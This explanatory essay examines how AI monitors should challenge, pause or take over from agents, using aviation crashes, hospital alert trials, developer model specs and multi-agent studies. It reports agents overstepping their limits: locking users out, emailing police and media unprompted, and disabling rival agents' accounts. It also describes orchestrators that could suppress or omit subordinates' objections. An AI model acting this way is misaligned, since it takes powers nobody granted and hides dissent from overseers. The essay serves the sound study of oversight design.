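Suppose an agent wants to delete a database that is 90 percent likely to be obsolete. Losing a live database would cost $100,000, while keeping an obsolete one until morning would cost $200. The expected cost of deleting it is 0.1 × $100,000, or $10,000, and the expected cost of stopping is 0.9 × $200, or $180. The agent should therefore stop by default, even though it is probably right.

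Suppose a security agent is about to lock an account that it believes an intruder is using. The monitor objects that the owner may be working late, and puts the chance of an intruder at 60 percent. Locking out the real owner would cost $500 in lost work, but leaving an intruder in the account would cost $20,000. The expected cost is $200 if the agent locks the account and $12,000 if it doesn't, so it should lock the account by default. The monitor can keep trying to reach someone, who can unlock the account later.

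In both cases, the safer default is the one whose result someone can easily undo. "Proceed" tends to be safer when the action is protective or when a delay causes irreversible harm. "Stop" tends to be safer for deletions, payments, publications and other actions that are hard to take back. If both choices could do irreversible harm, the developer should look for a smaller step, such as copying the database before deleting it.

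Stopping also needs preparation. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some customers in both and others in neither. By default, it could instead finish the current batch, check that the records match and then pause. Someone has to design and test this sequence in advance, as with the car's minimum-risk manoeuvre.

A passed deadline is not evidence that the action is right. If a monitor holds a doubtful deletion for an hour and then releases it because nobody replied, the deletion is as likely to be wrong as it was at the start. But the harm from delay, D, may grow over time. A food shipment may be fine after an hour's hold but ruined after three days. A sensible default can therefore change from "stop" to "proceed" when D has grown enough, but not merely because the supervisor is slow.

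## The last step: what a monitor may do when it is ignored

A default on timeout determines what happens when nobody answers a challenge, but it doesn't help when the decision-maker answers every challenge and carries on anyway. The monitor then needs a last step, and whoever grants it one has to consider who will bear the consequences if the monitor is wrong.

### First Air Flight 6560

On 20 August 2011, a Boeing 737 operated by the Canadian airline First Air hit a hill beside the runway at Resolute Bay, in the Arctic, and 12 of the 15 people on board died. The captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11H0002* includes a timed account of the first officer's attempts to change the captain's mind.

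The aircraft's compasses were wrong by at least 17 degrees on the final approach. The aircraft was drifting to the right, away from the localizer, the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, but on the captain's display it appeared to be converging on the beam. The first officer probably gave more weight to the satellite navigation and the localizer needle, which showed the drift.

| Seconds before impact | First officer | Captain |
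|---|---|---|
| 159 to 142 | Makes five statements about being off track | Replies that the autopilot is tracking properly |
| 95 | Disputes that they are on the localizer and mentions the hill to the right of the runway | Continues |
| 82 | Suggests abandoning the approach and solving the problem afterwards | Says he will continue |
| 71 | "We're 3 mile final; we're not configged" | Orders more flap |
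| 5 | Uses the captain's first name and adds "I don't like this" | Continues |
| 2 | "Go around" | Calls for go-around thrust a second later |

By then, the crew had passed two points where they should have gone around. The localizer needle had reached its limit, and the aircraft was unstable below 1,000 feet, flying 44 knots above its reference landing speed when the airline allowed no more than 20. The first officer mentioned both problems but never told the captain that either required a go-around. The captain took "not configged" as a reminder to finish setting the flaps.

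When the first officer finally used the standard words, the captain obeyed almost at once. An automatic "sink rate" warning had sounded two seconds earlier, so the captain may have been reacting to both the words and the warning.

Under First Air's two-communication rule, a pilot had to say "I have control" and take over if the other pilot neither replied nor made a corrective manoeuvre after two consecutive attempts to communicate. The captain of Flight 6560 kept replying, so on a plain reading the rule never applied. AHRQ's two-challenge rule would have applied, because a reply alone does not satisfy it.

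The Board thought the captain was subtly incapacitated, probably by stress and workload, which would have brought him under the rule. But the first officer would have had to recognise this while the captain was still talking and moving the controls, and the Board considers the rule deficient because it relies on the first officer's judgement. A trigger based on the flight path would have been easier for him to apply, because he could see whether the localizer needle was still at its limit after two challenges without assessing the captain's state of mind.

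The Board found no other guidance at First Air for dealing with a pilot who responds but does not change an unsafe course. It concluded that without clear authority to move from advising to taking control, the first officer "likely felt inhibited from doing so". Most of the airline's captains were surprised and uncomfortable when investigators asked how a first officer could take control from a captain who was not clearly incapacitated. Some pilots took up to 90 seconds to explain how they would start a go-around from the monitoring seat. Flight 6560 crashed 82 seconds after the first officer suggested abandoning the approach.

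Clear authority might not have been enough, though. At Mangalore in 2010, a first officer told his captain three times to go around but did not take control, and 158 people died when the aircraft overran the runway. Investigators partly blamed ambiguous instructions. At Yogyakarta in 2007, the company's instructions required the first officer to take control, but he didn't, and 21 people died. Accident files leave out the cases where a first officer took control and prevented a crash, but these two show that first officers don't always use the authority a manual gives them.

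In the version of PACE that the Board describes, the first officer takes over at the emergency step, saying "Captain, I have control". The first officer may go straight to this step if the danger is great enough. The Board says pilots need to practise this in realistic scenarios.

First Air chose a weaker remedy in November 2011, when it told crews that any member could command a go-around. The captain would still fly the aircraft but would no longer decide whether to continue. If the first officer is wrong, the flight normally loses a few minutes and some fuel, and the captain can try the landing again.

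Such situations are also common, which favours the weaker remedy. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada cites Flight Safety Foundation research in which 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches were unstable and crews continued 97 percent of those to a landing. At 2012 traffic levels, that is more than 800,000 landings a year, nearly all of them without an accident. If first officers seized the controls on each of those flights, they would probably cause some accidents themselves. In *TSB highlights worldwide problem with unstable approaches* (2014), the Board asked the regulator and the airlines to reduce the number of these landings and improve crew communications.

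### Five last steps and who pays for a mistake

Commanding a go-around is one of several possible last steps. The table lists five, from least to most powerful, using the example of the $48,000 payment to Harlow Packaging that a monitor suspected was fraudulent.

| Last step | What the monitor does | Who mainly pays if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record the objection | Logs its evidence and lets the payment go | Almost nobody |
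| Refuse to take part | Declines to prepare or approve the payment | The supervisor, who must get it done another way |
| Pause the action | Holds the payment | Harlow, which gets its money late |
| Go to a higher authority | Calls the finance director | The director, who loses time, and the supervisor, whose judgement comes into question |
| Take control | Cancels the payment and restores the old bank details | The company and Harlow, perhaps with nobody in a position to correct the mistake |

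Recording an objection has few downsides because it has little effect on what happens. If the monitor is right, the money is still lost, and the record only helps people find out why. However, the record may deter a supervisor who knows that someone will read it.

The power of a refusal depends on whether anyone needs the monitor's help. If every payment requires the monitor's approval, refusing blocks the payment. If an orchestrator can give the job to another agent, it may keep asking agents until one agrees. A refusal should therefore be recorded where the next agent and the supervisor will see it. In a cockpit, refusal is hardly an option, because a first officer who stops helping during an approach makes the flight more dangerous.

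Pausing the action and going to a higher authority work best together. Holding a payment gives the finance director time to respond before the bank sends the money, and calling her means the decision no longer rests only with the supervisor who ignored the warning. A mistake is much harder to undo if the monitor reports to someone outside the organisation, such as a regulator or a journalist. An investigation can harm an innocent employee, and nobody can take back confidential records once they have left the company.

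A first officer who wrongly takes control of a plane risks his career and his life, which gives him a reason to be careful, and sometimes too careful. An AI monitor risks nothing when it wrongly intervenes, so it has no such reason unless its developer counts needless pauses against it, as well as the errors it misses.

### A pause that was hard to lift

Even a pause can do serious harm if the person who needs the action cannot lift the pause quickly. Hospitals have tested this with software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, note that doctors who get too many alerts may override even important ones. One response is to make an alert harder to override.

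Strom and colleagues tested an alert that was almost impossible to override in a randomised trial at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia, reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010). The alert was meant to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to receive the alert or to a control group. They counted a success when the clinician went ten minutes without reordering the drug that had triggered the alert.

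Clinicians responded as intended to 57.2 percent of alerts in the hard-stop group (111 of 194), compared with 13.5 percent in the control group (20 of 148). But the trial ended early because four patients who needed immediate treatment had to wait for it, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

The two drugs do interact, as the alert warned, but it could not account for the particular patients for whom waiting was dangerous. Those patients bore the consequences of its mistakes, although neither they nor their doctors had chosen the rule. There were four delays in 194 alerts, or about 2 percent. The trial's main result counts orders, not bleeds, so it does not show whether the alert harmed more patients than it protected. The people who decided to stop the trial had to weigh the delays they had seen without knowing how large the alert's benefit was.

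The hospital could let the doctor lift the pause at once by giving a reason, which a pharmacist would check afterwards. But doctors might get used to typing "urgent", and the hospital would again have alerts that everyone ignores. Requiring a password, as in the system Nasuhara and colleagues studied, is a slightly higher barrier. Requiring a second person to agree is higher still, but it works only if that person answers within minutes. A developer who applies the cost rule for timeouts with an average value for D, the harm from delay, will miss the few cases in which delay is the main danger.

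### Opposite orders over Überlingen

If a monitor can give orders, those orders may conflict with someone else's. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. About 43 seconds before they collided, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's onboard collision warning system, TCAS, told them to climb. The Boeing's TCAS told its crew to descend.

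The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed, and he repeated his order to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The monitor, TCAS, had detected the danger in time and given the right instruction in plain words, and a crew member had drawn attention to it. But the crew had no clear rule about whose order to follow. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation found in its *Investigation Report* (2004) that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated controllers' instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid.

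The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, later clarified the rule. Pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even when it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

TCAS takes precedence over the controller because it has fresher information and coordinates its instruction with the TCAS on the other aircraft, so a crew that disobeys disrupts the plan for both aircraft. The precedence doesn't rest on machines being generally more reliable than controllers. It covers only a few seconds of climbing or descending, after which the controller is in charge again.

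AI systems with several monitors can have the same problem. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database. A security monitor notices an unknown login and orders the agent to stop, while a data monitor notices half-copied records and orders it to finish. An agent that obeys the most recent order may switch back and forth. The developer could decide that the security monitor's order takes priority until a named engineer resolves the conflict, and that the agent must tell both monitors which order it is following. At Überlingen, the controller might have changed his instruction if he had known what TCAS was telling the crew.

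### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Developers of language models have written their own rules for a model that disagrees with its principals, the people and companies it takes instructions from. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Under this document, Claude may object in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It may also report a concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority to do so has approved using the channel for that purpose.

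The constitution rules out deception, sabotage, escaping from human control and resisting shutdown or retraining. It also rules out pretending to help while deliberately doing poor work. Claude need not explain why it declines, but it must be open about not helping. thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, considers this openness a good rule for people too. A hidden refusal would be especially harmful in a chain of agents, since the next agent would build on work it wrongly believed was sound.

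Askell and colleagues accept that a model could in principle be justified in reporting severe human misconduct to outsiders without permission once it had tried everything else. For now, though, they want Claude to basically rule this out, because its judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. They acknowledge that an exemplary human professional might act differently.

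Some of their reasons apply to any AI monitor. A model often cannot check who it is dealing with or what else is happening in the company, and someone may be trying to trick it into acting. All copies of a model also share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so one bad disposition can produce the same mistake in many places. A model that takes over too readily could disrupt thousands of companies in one week, whereas a first officer with the same fault endangers only his own flights.

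The constitution treats misconduct by other AI systems differently. Claude should report it to its principals without being asked. So a Claude monitor that sees an orchestrator deleting evidence can tell the human in charge. The restriction on reporting matters mostly when that human is at fault.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions in a chain of command from OpenAI to developers to users. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), models must obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer partial answer. A model may point out that an instruction seems to work against the user's own goals, but should then respect the user's decision. It also must not adopt whistleblowing or vigilantism as a goal of its own. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an 18 August 2026 update on topics such as relationships with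 teenagers and false premises, but mention no change to the rules on dissent.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for this restraint. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal on their own initiative. This holds even in cases where some people would disagree with the result.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on refusal. Anthropic lets Claude decline tasks it judges sufficiently unethical, while OpenAI ties refusal more closely to categories set out in advance. Both allow a model to object and refuse, but bar it from going to outsiders on its own initiative. A developer can still give a monitor a tool for pausing payments or calling a director. A model that uses the tool as instructed is following its principals' orders, even if it overrules the supervisor on duty.

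These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Whether the models do so under pressure is a matter for experiments.

### Agents that contact outsiders

*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) describes tests in which Claude Opus 4 had access to the command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction to take initiative. The model frequently took bold action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the media and the police. Locking users out is taking control, the most powerful step on the ladder, and no one had given the model the authority to do that.

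*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) examined when this happens by giving agents ordinary tasks in staged workplaces where the files contained evidence of misconduct. An agent counted as whistleblowing if it disclosed the suspected misconduct to someone outside the conversation, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge.

The rate varied widely between model families. It rose substantially when the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before its task) encouraged the agent to act morally. It fell when the task was more complex, and when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow that gave it other obvious things to do.

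A developer could therefore change how an agent responds to wrongdoing by editing a sentence about ethics that was never meant to cover reporting. The effect of task complexity resembles the case of the first officer of Flight 6560, whom the Board described as task-saturated, but the causes may differ. An agent with a long task might overlook the evidence, or it might see the evidence and treat it as outside its task.

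Agents might act more dramatically when they recognise that they are being tested. The researchers looked for signs of such recognition in the models' answers and internal activity, and found less than in comparable earlier work. A larger limitation is that they staged the misconduct, so an agent that reported it was usually right about the facts. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would accuse an innocent person. For example, an agent that finds two versions of a clinical trial's results in a folder may be unable to tell from the files there whether it is looking at fraud or at a correction that the company has already reported to the regulator.

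### The case for pausing without taking over

A common-sense compromise is to let an AI monitor pause an action but not take over the work. If the monitor is wrong to pause, the original plan is still intact and a person can restart it. Pausing also takes less skill than taking over, since a monitor may be able to tell that a database migration is going wrong without knowing how to complete it. And an attacker who tricks the monitor can stop the work but cannot use the monitor to move money or rewrite records. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, similarly falls back to a human after repeated denials.

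The comparison can be put in numbers. Let *m* be the chance that the monitor is right, W the loss if the mistaken action goes ahead, and s the share of that loss that a pause would prevent. Let D be the cost of a needless pause and H the cost of a needless takeover. If we generously assume that a justified takeover prevents the whole loss, the expected cost is

pause: *m*(1 − s)W + (1 − *m*)D

takeover: (1 − *m*)H

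Suppose a monitor estimates an 80 percent chance that an agent is about to corrupt a database worth $100,000. A needless pause costs $200, and a needless takeover costs $40,000 because it would undo a day of good work. If a pause prevents 95 percent of the damage, its expected cost is $4,040, made up of $4,000 in remaining damage and $40 for the chance that the pause was needless. A takeover that prevents all the damage has an expected cost of $8,000. The pause is better if it prevents more than about 90 percent of the damage. If it prevents only half, its expected cost rises to $40,040, and the monitor should take over.

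Everything therefore depends on s, and the case for pausing is weakest here because it assumes that a stopped system is safe. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, a patient with a serious infection gets worse while the order is on hold, and an intruder keeps copying files while a security agent is paused. A pause also returns the decision to a person. If that person is making the mistake or committing the fraud, they can lift the pause and continue. A monitor that may only pause could be right about a disaster and still be unable to prevent it. The first officers at Resolute Bay, Mangalore and Yogyakarta were in roughly this position, and a rule against taking control would have been the wrong lesson from those accidents.

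There are two partial answers. If the decision-maker might be at fault, only someone else should be able to lift the pause, as when the finance director decides on the Harlow payment. Where stopping is dangerous, the developer can prepare a protective action and let the monitor trigger only that action. Examples include a go-around and the minimum-risk manoeuvre in an automated car. A security monitor could be allowed to disconnect one server from the network but not to delete accounts or change passwords. The monitor could then do more than pause, but people would have chosen and tested its one forceful action when they had time to think.

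Neither answer covers an emergency that nobody foresaw and in which no competent person can be reached. Some of these emergencies will end badly if the monitor has no authority to take over. Pilots accept the opposite risk, that a first officer will take over when they shouldn't, partly because a first officer is a qualified pilot. The first officer on Flight 6560 had 4,848 flying hours and had been a captain on another type of aircraft. An AI monitor has no comparable licence, and a developer who wanted to let it take over would first need to know how often it does so when it shouldn't.

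## Who must answer a challenge, and whether they listen

A monitor that pauses a payment and calls the finance director achieves little if she releases the payment without looking at the evidence. The procedure therefore has to give duties to whoever receives a challenge, as well as to the challenger. At a minimum, they should acknowledge the challenge, give a reason if they reject it, and not penalise the challenger for raising it.

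### What counts as an answer

Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, studied 45 transcripts of conversations between flight crews, controllers and other staff before crashes and near misses. They found 172 occasions when someone raised a safety concern and sorted the responses into good and poor listening. Good listening meant acting on the concern, declining it, asking about it or adding information. Poor listening meant dismissing it, ignoring it or only appearing to take it up.

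Someone can listen well and still reject a concern, because the person who speaks up is sometimes wrong. Before United 9963 took off in 1968, a horn warned of an incorrect take-off setting. The captain said it must be the trim, and the first officer replied that the trim was in the green band. The first officer properly rejected the captain's explanation by giving a reason the captain could check, but this ruled out only one possible cause. The crew took off while still looking for the actual cause, and the aircraft struck a ditch and caught fire.

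Listeners rarely dismissed a concern openly. On Kalitta 808, the captain answered a stall warning from his crew with "I got it, back off", and the aircraft stalled and crashed. More often, listeners failed to address the concern. Before TWA 514 hit a mountain in 1974, the first officer complained that the altitude reading was jumping around, and the captain replied about a different instrument.

An answer can also be prompt and accurate without addressing the concern. In 2017 the crew of Air Canada 759 lined up to land on a taxiway where several aircraft were waiting. They told the controller that they could see lights on the runway and asked him to confirm their clearance. He replied that nobody was on the runway but them. This was true, but it did not explain the lights, and the crew continued the approach. A pilot on the taxiway then said over the shared radio frequency that Air Canada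 759 was heading for the taxiway, and the controller ordered a go-around.

The duty to acknowledge should therefore require the receiver to repeat the evidence and say what they found when they checked it, not just reply "received" or "confirmed". If the controller had been required to explain the lights, he might have realised that he couldn't.

Pandolfo and colleagues selected flights that went wrong or nearly did, so their transcripts can't show how often crews listen well on ordinary flights. It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether a person who ignored a concern had heard it.

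### A recorded reason for saying no

Research on antibiotic prescribing provides some evidence that requiring people to give reasons can change their decisions. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a pilot trial in which clinicians saw an alert when they prescribed an antibiotic for an acute respiratory infection. The alert summarised the guidelines and asked for a written justification, which other clinicians would see in the patient's record. If the clinician gave none, the record would say "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the prescription did not have to write anything.

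The pilot found no significant effect, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large fall or a large rise in prescribing. According to the review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a larger trial by the same group later found a reduction of 7 percentage points in inappropriate prescribing.

That effect is smaller than the one Strom and colleagues got from their drug alert, which was almost impossible to override. But a clinician who had to give a reason could still prescribe at once, so an urgent patient did not have to wait. The default sentence also let colleagues see when a clinician had given no reason.

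A developer could likewise require an orchestrator to enter a reason before it can reject a challenge. The monitor and the engineer on call would both see the reason, or see that there was none. Because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything, the orchestrator should also have to include a record that supports the reason, such as the log entry for a phone call.

### Three tests of senior agents

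A receiver who has to give reasons may still decide without weighing the evidence. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RI-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether senior AI agents weigh the evidence before deciding. "RI" stands for role integrity, meaning that an agent still does what its position requires when it uses material from subordinates.

Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, played senior roles in 12,392 runs. The researchers prepared the subordinates' material in advance and changed parts of it while keeping the underlying case the same. The agents could read and search the case files but had no other tools. They worked in three settings:

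- **Court.** A judge ruled on one of 120 US Supreme Court cases. The researchers had put a false procedural fact into one side's argument, usually about what the lower court had decided, and left the correct record in the files. The judge failed if the ruling stated the false fact as true.
- **Peer review.** An area chair read four reviews of a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and made a recommendation. A program chair then decided whether to accept the paper. In the main test, which used 118 papers, three vague reviews argued against the conference's real decision and one detailed review argued for it. The chairs failed if the final decision followed the three vague reviews.
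- **Parliament.** The chair of a UK parliamentary committee wrote a report from witnesses' written evidence in one of 120 inquiries. The researchers had attached two limitations, such as a small sample or a short time period, to a main claim by each of two witnesses. The chair failed if the report cited a claim without either of its limitations.

Each model did the tasks with a basic prompt, which gave only its role and task, and with a longer prompt that also listed the role's duties.

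| Failure | Range across models, basic prompt | All models, basic prompt | All models, duties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling repeats the false fact | 0–7% | About 3% | About 3% |
| Decision follows the vague majority | 20–71% | 48% | 28% |
| Cited claim loses both limitations | 20–65% | 47% | 33% |

Judges repeated the false fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9 percent. The cases are public, so the models may have avoided the error by recalling them from training rather than by checking. With the basic prompt, only 9 percent of rulings explicitly corrected the error, so the side that made the false statement would seldom have heard about it.

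The misleading reviews account for only about 17 of the 48 points in the peer-review result, because agents that saw only the paper already disagreed with the conference's real decision 31 percent of the time. The effect differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 followed the vague majority no more often than its judgments from the papers alone would predict, while GLM-5.3 followed it 47 points more often.

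Removing the numerical scores from the reviews made almost no difference, so the agents were not just averaging scores. But in a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, agents followed a two-to-one majority of reviewers 28 percent of the time and a four-to-one majority 62 percent of the time. A monitor with good evidence could similarly be overruled if several other agents had each reported that a plan looked fine.

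The program chair was supposed to be a second check, but its decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 runs with the basic prompt. Even when instructed to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it agreed in 891 of 939 runs. The two agents may have reached some of these decisions independently, since they read the same files, and the test had no program chair that decided without seeing the recommendation. Still, a program chair that agrees with the area chair about 95 percent of the time will catch few of its mistakes.

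The parliamentary reports often left out the stated limits of findings. The 47 percent figure is better for comparing models than as an absolute rate, because three human annotators who judged a sample of the reports gave estimates of the loss that ranged from 14 to 85 percent. The measure also excludes claims that the report never cited, which made up more than half of all claims under the basic prompt.

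The agents had usually opened every file in the case, so their failures did not come from skipping evidence. General ability did not guarantee good results either, since GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on a general capability index but had the worst combined score on RI-Bench. Xie and colleagues did not run the same tasks without a hierarchy, so the failures may come more from how models handle long and conflicting material than from their senior position.

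### What a list of duties changed

Listing the duties helped in two of the three settings. The chairs followed vague majorities less often, and the committee reports kept more limitations. Among the 723 claims that the reports cited under both prompts, the share cited without limitations fell from 46 to 33 percent, so the improvement did not come only from citing different claims. In court, the judges repeated the false fact about as often as before but corrected it in 25 percent of rulings, up from 9 percent.

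Listing the duties also made chairs more likely to reject a good majority. In a control condition, three detailed reviews argued for the conference's real decision and one vague review argued against it. The chairs sided with the majority 99 percent of the time under the basic prompt and 91 percent when the prompt listed the duties. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 99 to 84 percent.

Whether listing the duties helps overall depends on how often the majority is wrong. Judged against the real decisions, listing them corrects 20 of every 100 wrong majority decisions and spoils 8 of every 100 right ones. If the majority is wrong on 50 papers out of 100, listing the duties corrects 10 decisions and spoils 4. If the majority is wrong on 20, it corrects 4 and spoils about 6. The two effects balance when the majority is wrong on about 29 papers in 100.

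Another part of the study used 119 papers on which the real reviewers had split three to one. The majority of reviewers disagreed with the conference's decision about 22 percent of the time, so on papers like those the duties could do slightly more harm than good. The comparison is rough, because the conference's decisions don't prove a paper's quality. But it suggests that a developer who tells an orchestrator to "take dissent seriously" should also count how many sound decisions it then reverses.

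Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the same trade-off among agents of equal rank. In one experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. Facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The group scores alone do not show whether agents did not share their facts or shared them and were ignored.

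In another experiment, an agent relied on four scouts for information, and one of them sometimes lied. Weaker models were worse at discounting the liar's reports. Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical would fix one problem and worsen the other. A receiver needs some way to tell which challenges to trust.

### Warnings that the receiver can check

One way to earn that trust is to make a claim the receiver can check. The senior agents in RI-Bench did best on the court task, where the disputed point was a single fact and the correct answer was in the files. They did much worse when they had to judge the quality of arguments or keep a caveat in a summary. The tasks also differed in length and subject, so these results suggest but don't prove that warnings work better when the receiver can check them.

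The court test also showed only that agents rarely accept a false statement, and did not test whether they act on a true warning. More direct evidence comes from a version of the peer-review task that set two detailed reviews against two vague ones. When the detailed reviews supported the real decision, the chairs agreed with them 86 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent when they saw only the paper. When the detailed reviews opposed the real decision, the chairs agreed with them 51 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when they saw only the paper.

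Detail therefore made a case more persuasive by roughly the same amount whether the case was right or wrong. A mistaken monitor that writes at length about a database could persuade an orchestrator as well as a correct one. To guard against this, the receiver needs a claim they can test for themselves.

Suppose a monitor thinks an agent is losing customer orders while moving them to a new database. The monitor could tell the orchestrator, "The old database has 4,120 orders and the new one has 3,987. You can confirm this by counting the rows in both." Within seconds, the orchestrator can either confirm that 133 orders are missing or see that the monitor counted the wrong table and reject the challenge for that reason. If the monitor had written only "This migration looks risky," the orchestrator would have nothing to check.

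Limitations, such as a count that is ten minutes old, belong in a separate field. Some concerns cannot be checked in this way, such as a monitor's suspicion that a customer email is cruel or that a plan breaks the spirit of a contract. The monitor can still quote the relevant sentence, but the receiver will have to use judgement, and RI-Bench gives little reason to rely on an AI receiver for that.

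### When the only route runs through the manager

A subordinate agent usually reports concerns to the orchestrator that gave it the task. This works badly when the concern is about the task itself, because the orchestrator then has a reason to reject the concern.

Anthropic tested what agents do when others get in their way. Three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The copies soon assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

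The experiment shows that agents with a goal can treat interference as hostile and remove its source. These agents were equals with conflicting instructions, so it doesn't show how a manager treats a subordinate that refuses a task. An orchestrator could suppress a subordinate's objection without malicious software by giving the task to another agent, restarting the subordinate without its memory of the problem, or leaving the objection out of its report to the human in charge. An orchestrator with no hostile aim could also omit the objection, as the committee chairs in RI-Bench omitted the limitations their witnesses had stated.

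The subordinate therefore needs a second route for its messages, where the orchestrator cannot block or edit them. The human should receive the subordinate's own words, along with any summary. If an orchestrator replaces an agent soon after that agent raised a challenge, someone other than the orchestrator should review why.

The duty not to penalise a challenger extends to the ratings an orchestrator gives other agents. A developer may use these ratings to decide which agents to keep or how to train them. If the orchestrator gives low ratings to agents that delay its work by challenging it, later versions will probably object less, even when they are right. The developer should score a challenge by whether the evidence justified it, and someone other than the challenged agent should make that judgement. AHRQ notes that, among people, the way someone responds to a challenge can set the tone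 for later ones.

### A nurse between the alarm and the doctor

Some hospitals send automated warnings to an independent person first. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated such a programme at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Every hour, software used each ward patient's health record to estimate the risk that the patient would die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It raised an alert when that risk reached 8 percent.

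The ward staff did not see these alerts, because the designers wanted to avoid tiring them with alarms. A concern moved through four steps instead:

1. A specially trained nurse working remotely received the alert and reviewed the patient's chart.
2. The remote nurse contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examined the patient. Rapid-response nurses were on duty at all hours and had no regular patients of their own.
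3. The rapid-response nurse contacted the patient's doctor, who decided on treatment, a transfer to intensive care or a palliative care consultation.
4. The remote nurse kept watching the patient's progress and checked that staff followed the procedure.

The doctor still made the decision, but heard about the problem from a colleague who had just seen the patient. The fourth step also matters because someone outside the ward would notice if nothing happened.

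The programme started at 19 hospitals at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. This let the researchers compare patients who triggered an alert at hospitals that had the programme to patients who would have triggered one at hospitals that did not have it yet. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8 percent of the first group (15,487 hospital stays) and 20.4 percent of the second (28,462 stays) had died. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16 percent lower with the programme (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 22 percent). Mortality among ward patients without alerts did not rise, so the extra attention to patients with alerts does not seem to have harmed the others.

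The researchers did not assign patients at random, and they could not tell which part of the programme had helped. They found no clear differences in the treatments or measurements that patients received, so it is unclear how the programme would have saved lives. They could not rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture as an explanation. The software also caught only about half of the patients who got worse, so ward staff still had to raise concerns themselves. The remote nurses were shared by 21 hospitals, an arrangement many hospitals could not afford.

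Earlier studies give mixed support for this kind of routing. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which ward nurses largely ignored an automated score, and the score did not change mortality or admissions to intensive care. A randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues sent alerts to a rapid-response team. Patients went home sooner, but mortality again did not change. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reported 173 deaths among 2,139 patients before two British wards began sending abnormal readings to such a team, and 147 among 2,263 afterwards, but a simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The California result may therefore owe as much to the staffing and follow-up as to who got the alarm first.

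### Choosing the route

A monitor can send its challenge to the decision-maker, to an independent party or to both.

| Route | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Time is short, or the decision-maker probably has information that the monitor lacks | The decision-maker may dismiss the challenge |
| Independent party | The decision-maker is overloaded with alarms or may be at fault | It takes longer, and the independent party may lack context or authority |
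| Both | The harm would be serious and hard to undo | It takes up more attention, and the two may disagree or each leave it to the other |

Minor problems should usually take the direct route, since the decision-maker can often settle them with one fact. It is also the only practical route when there are just seconds to act. The hospital programme had time to pass an alert through two nurses because the software forecast 12 hours ahead.

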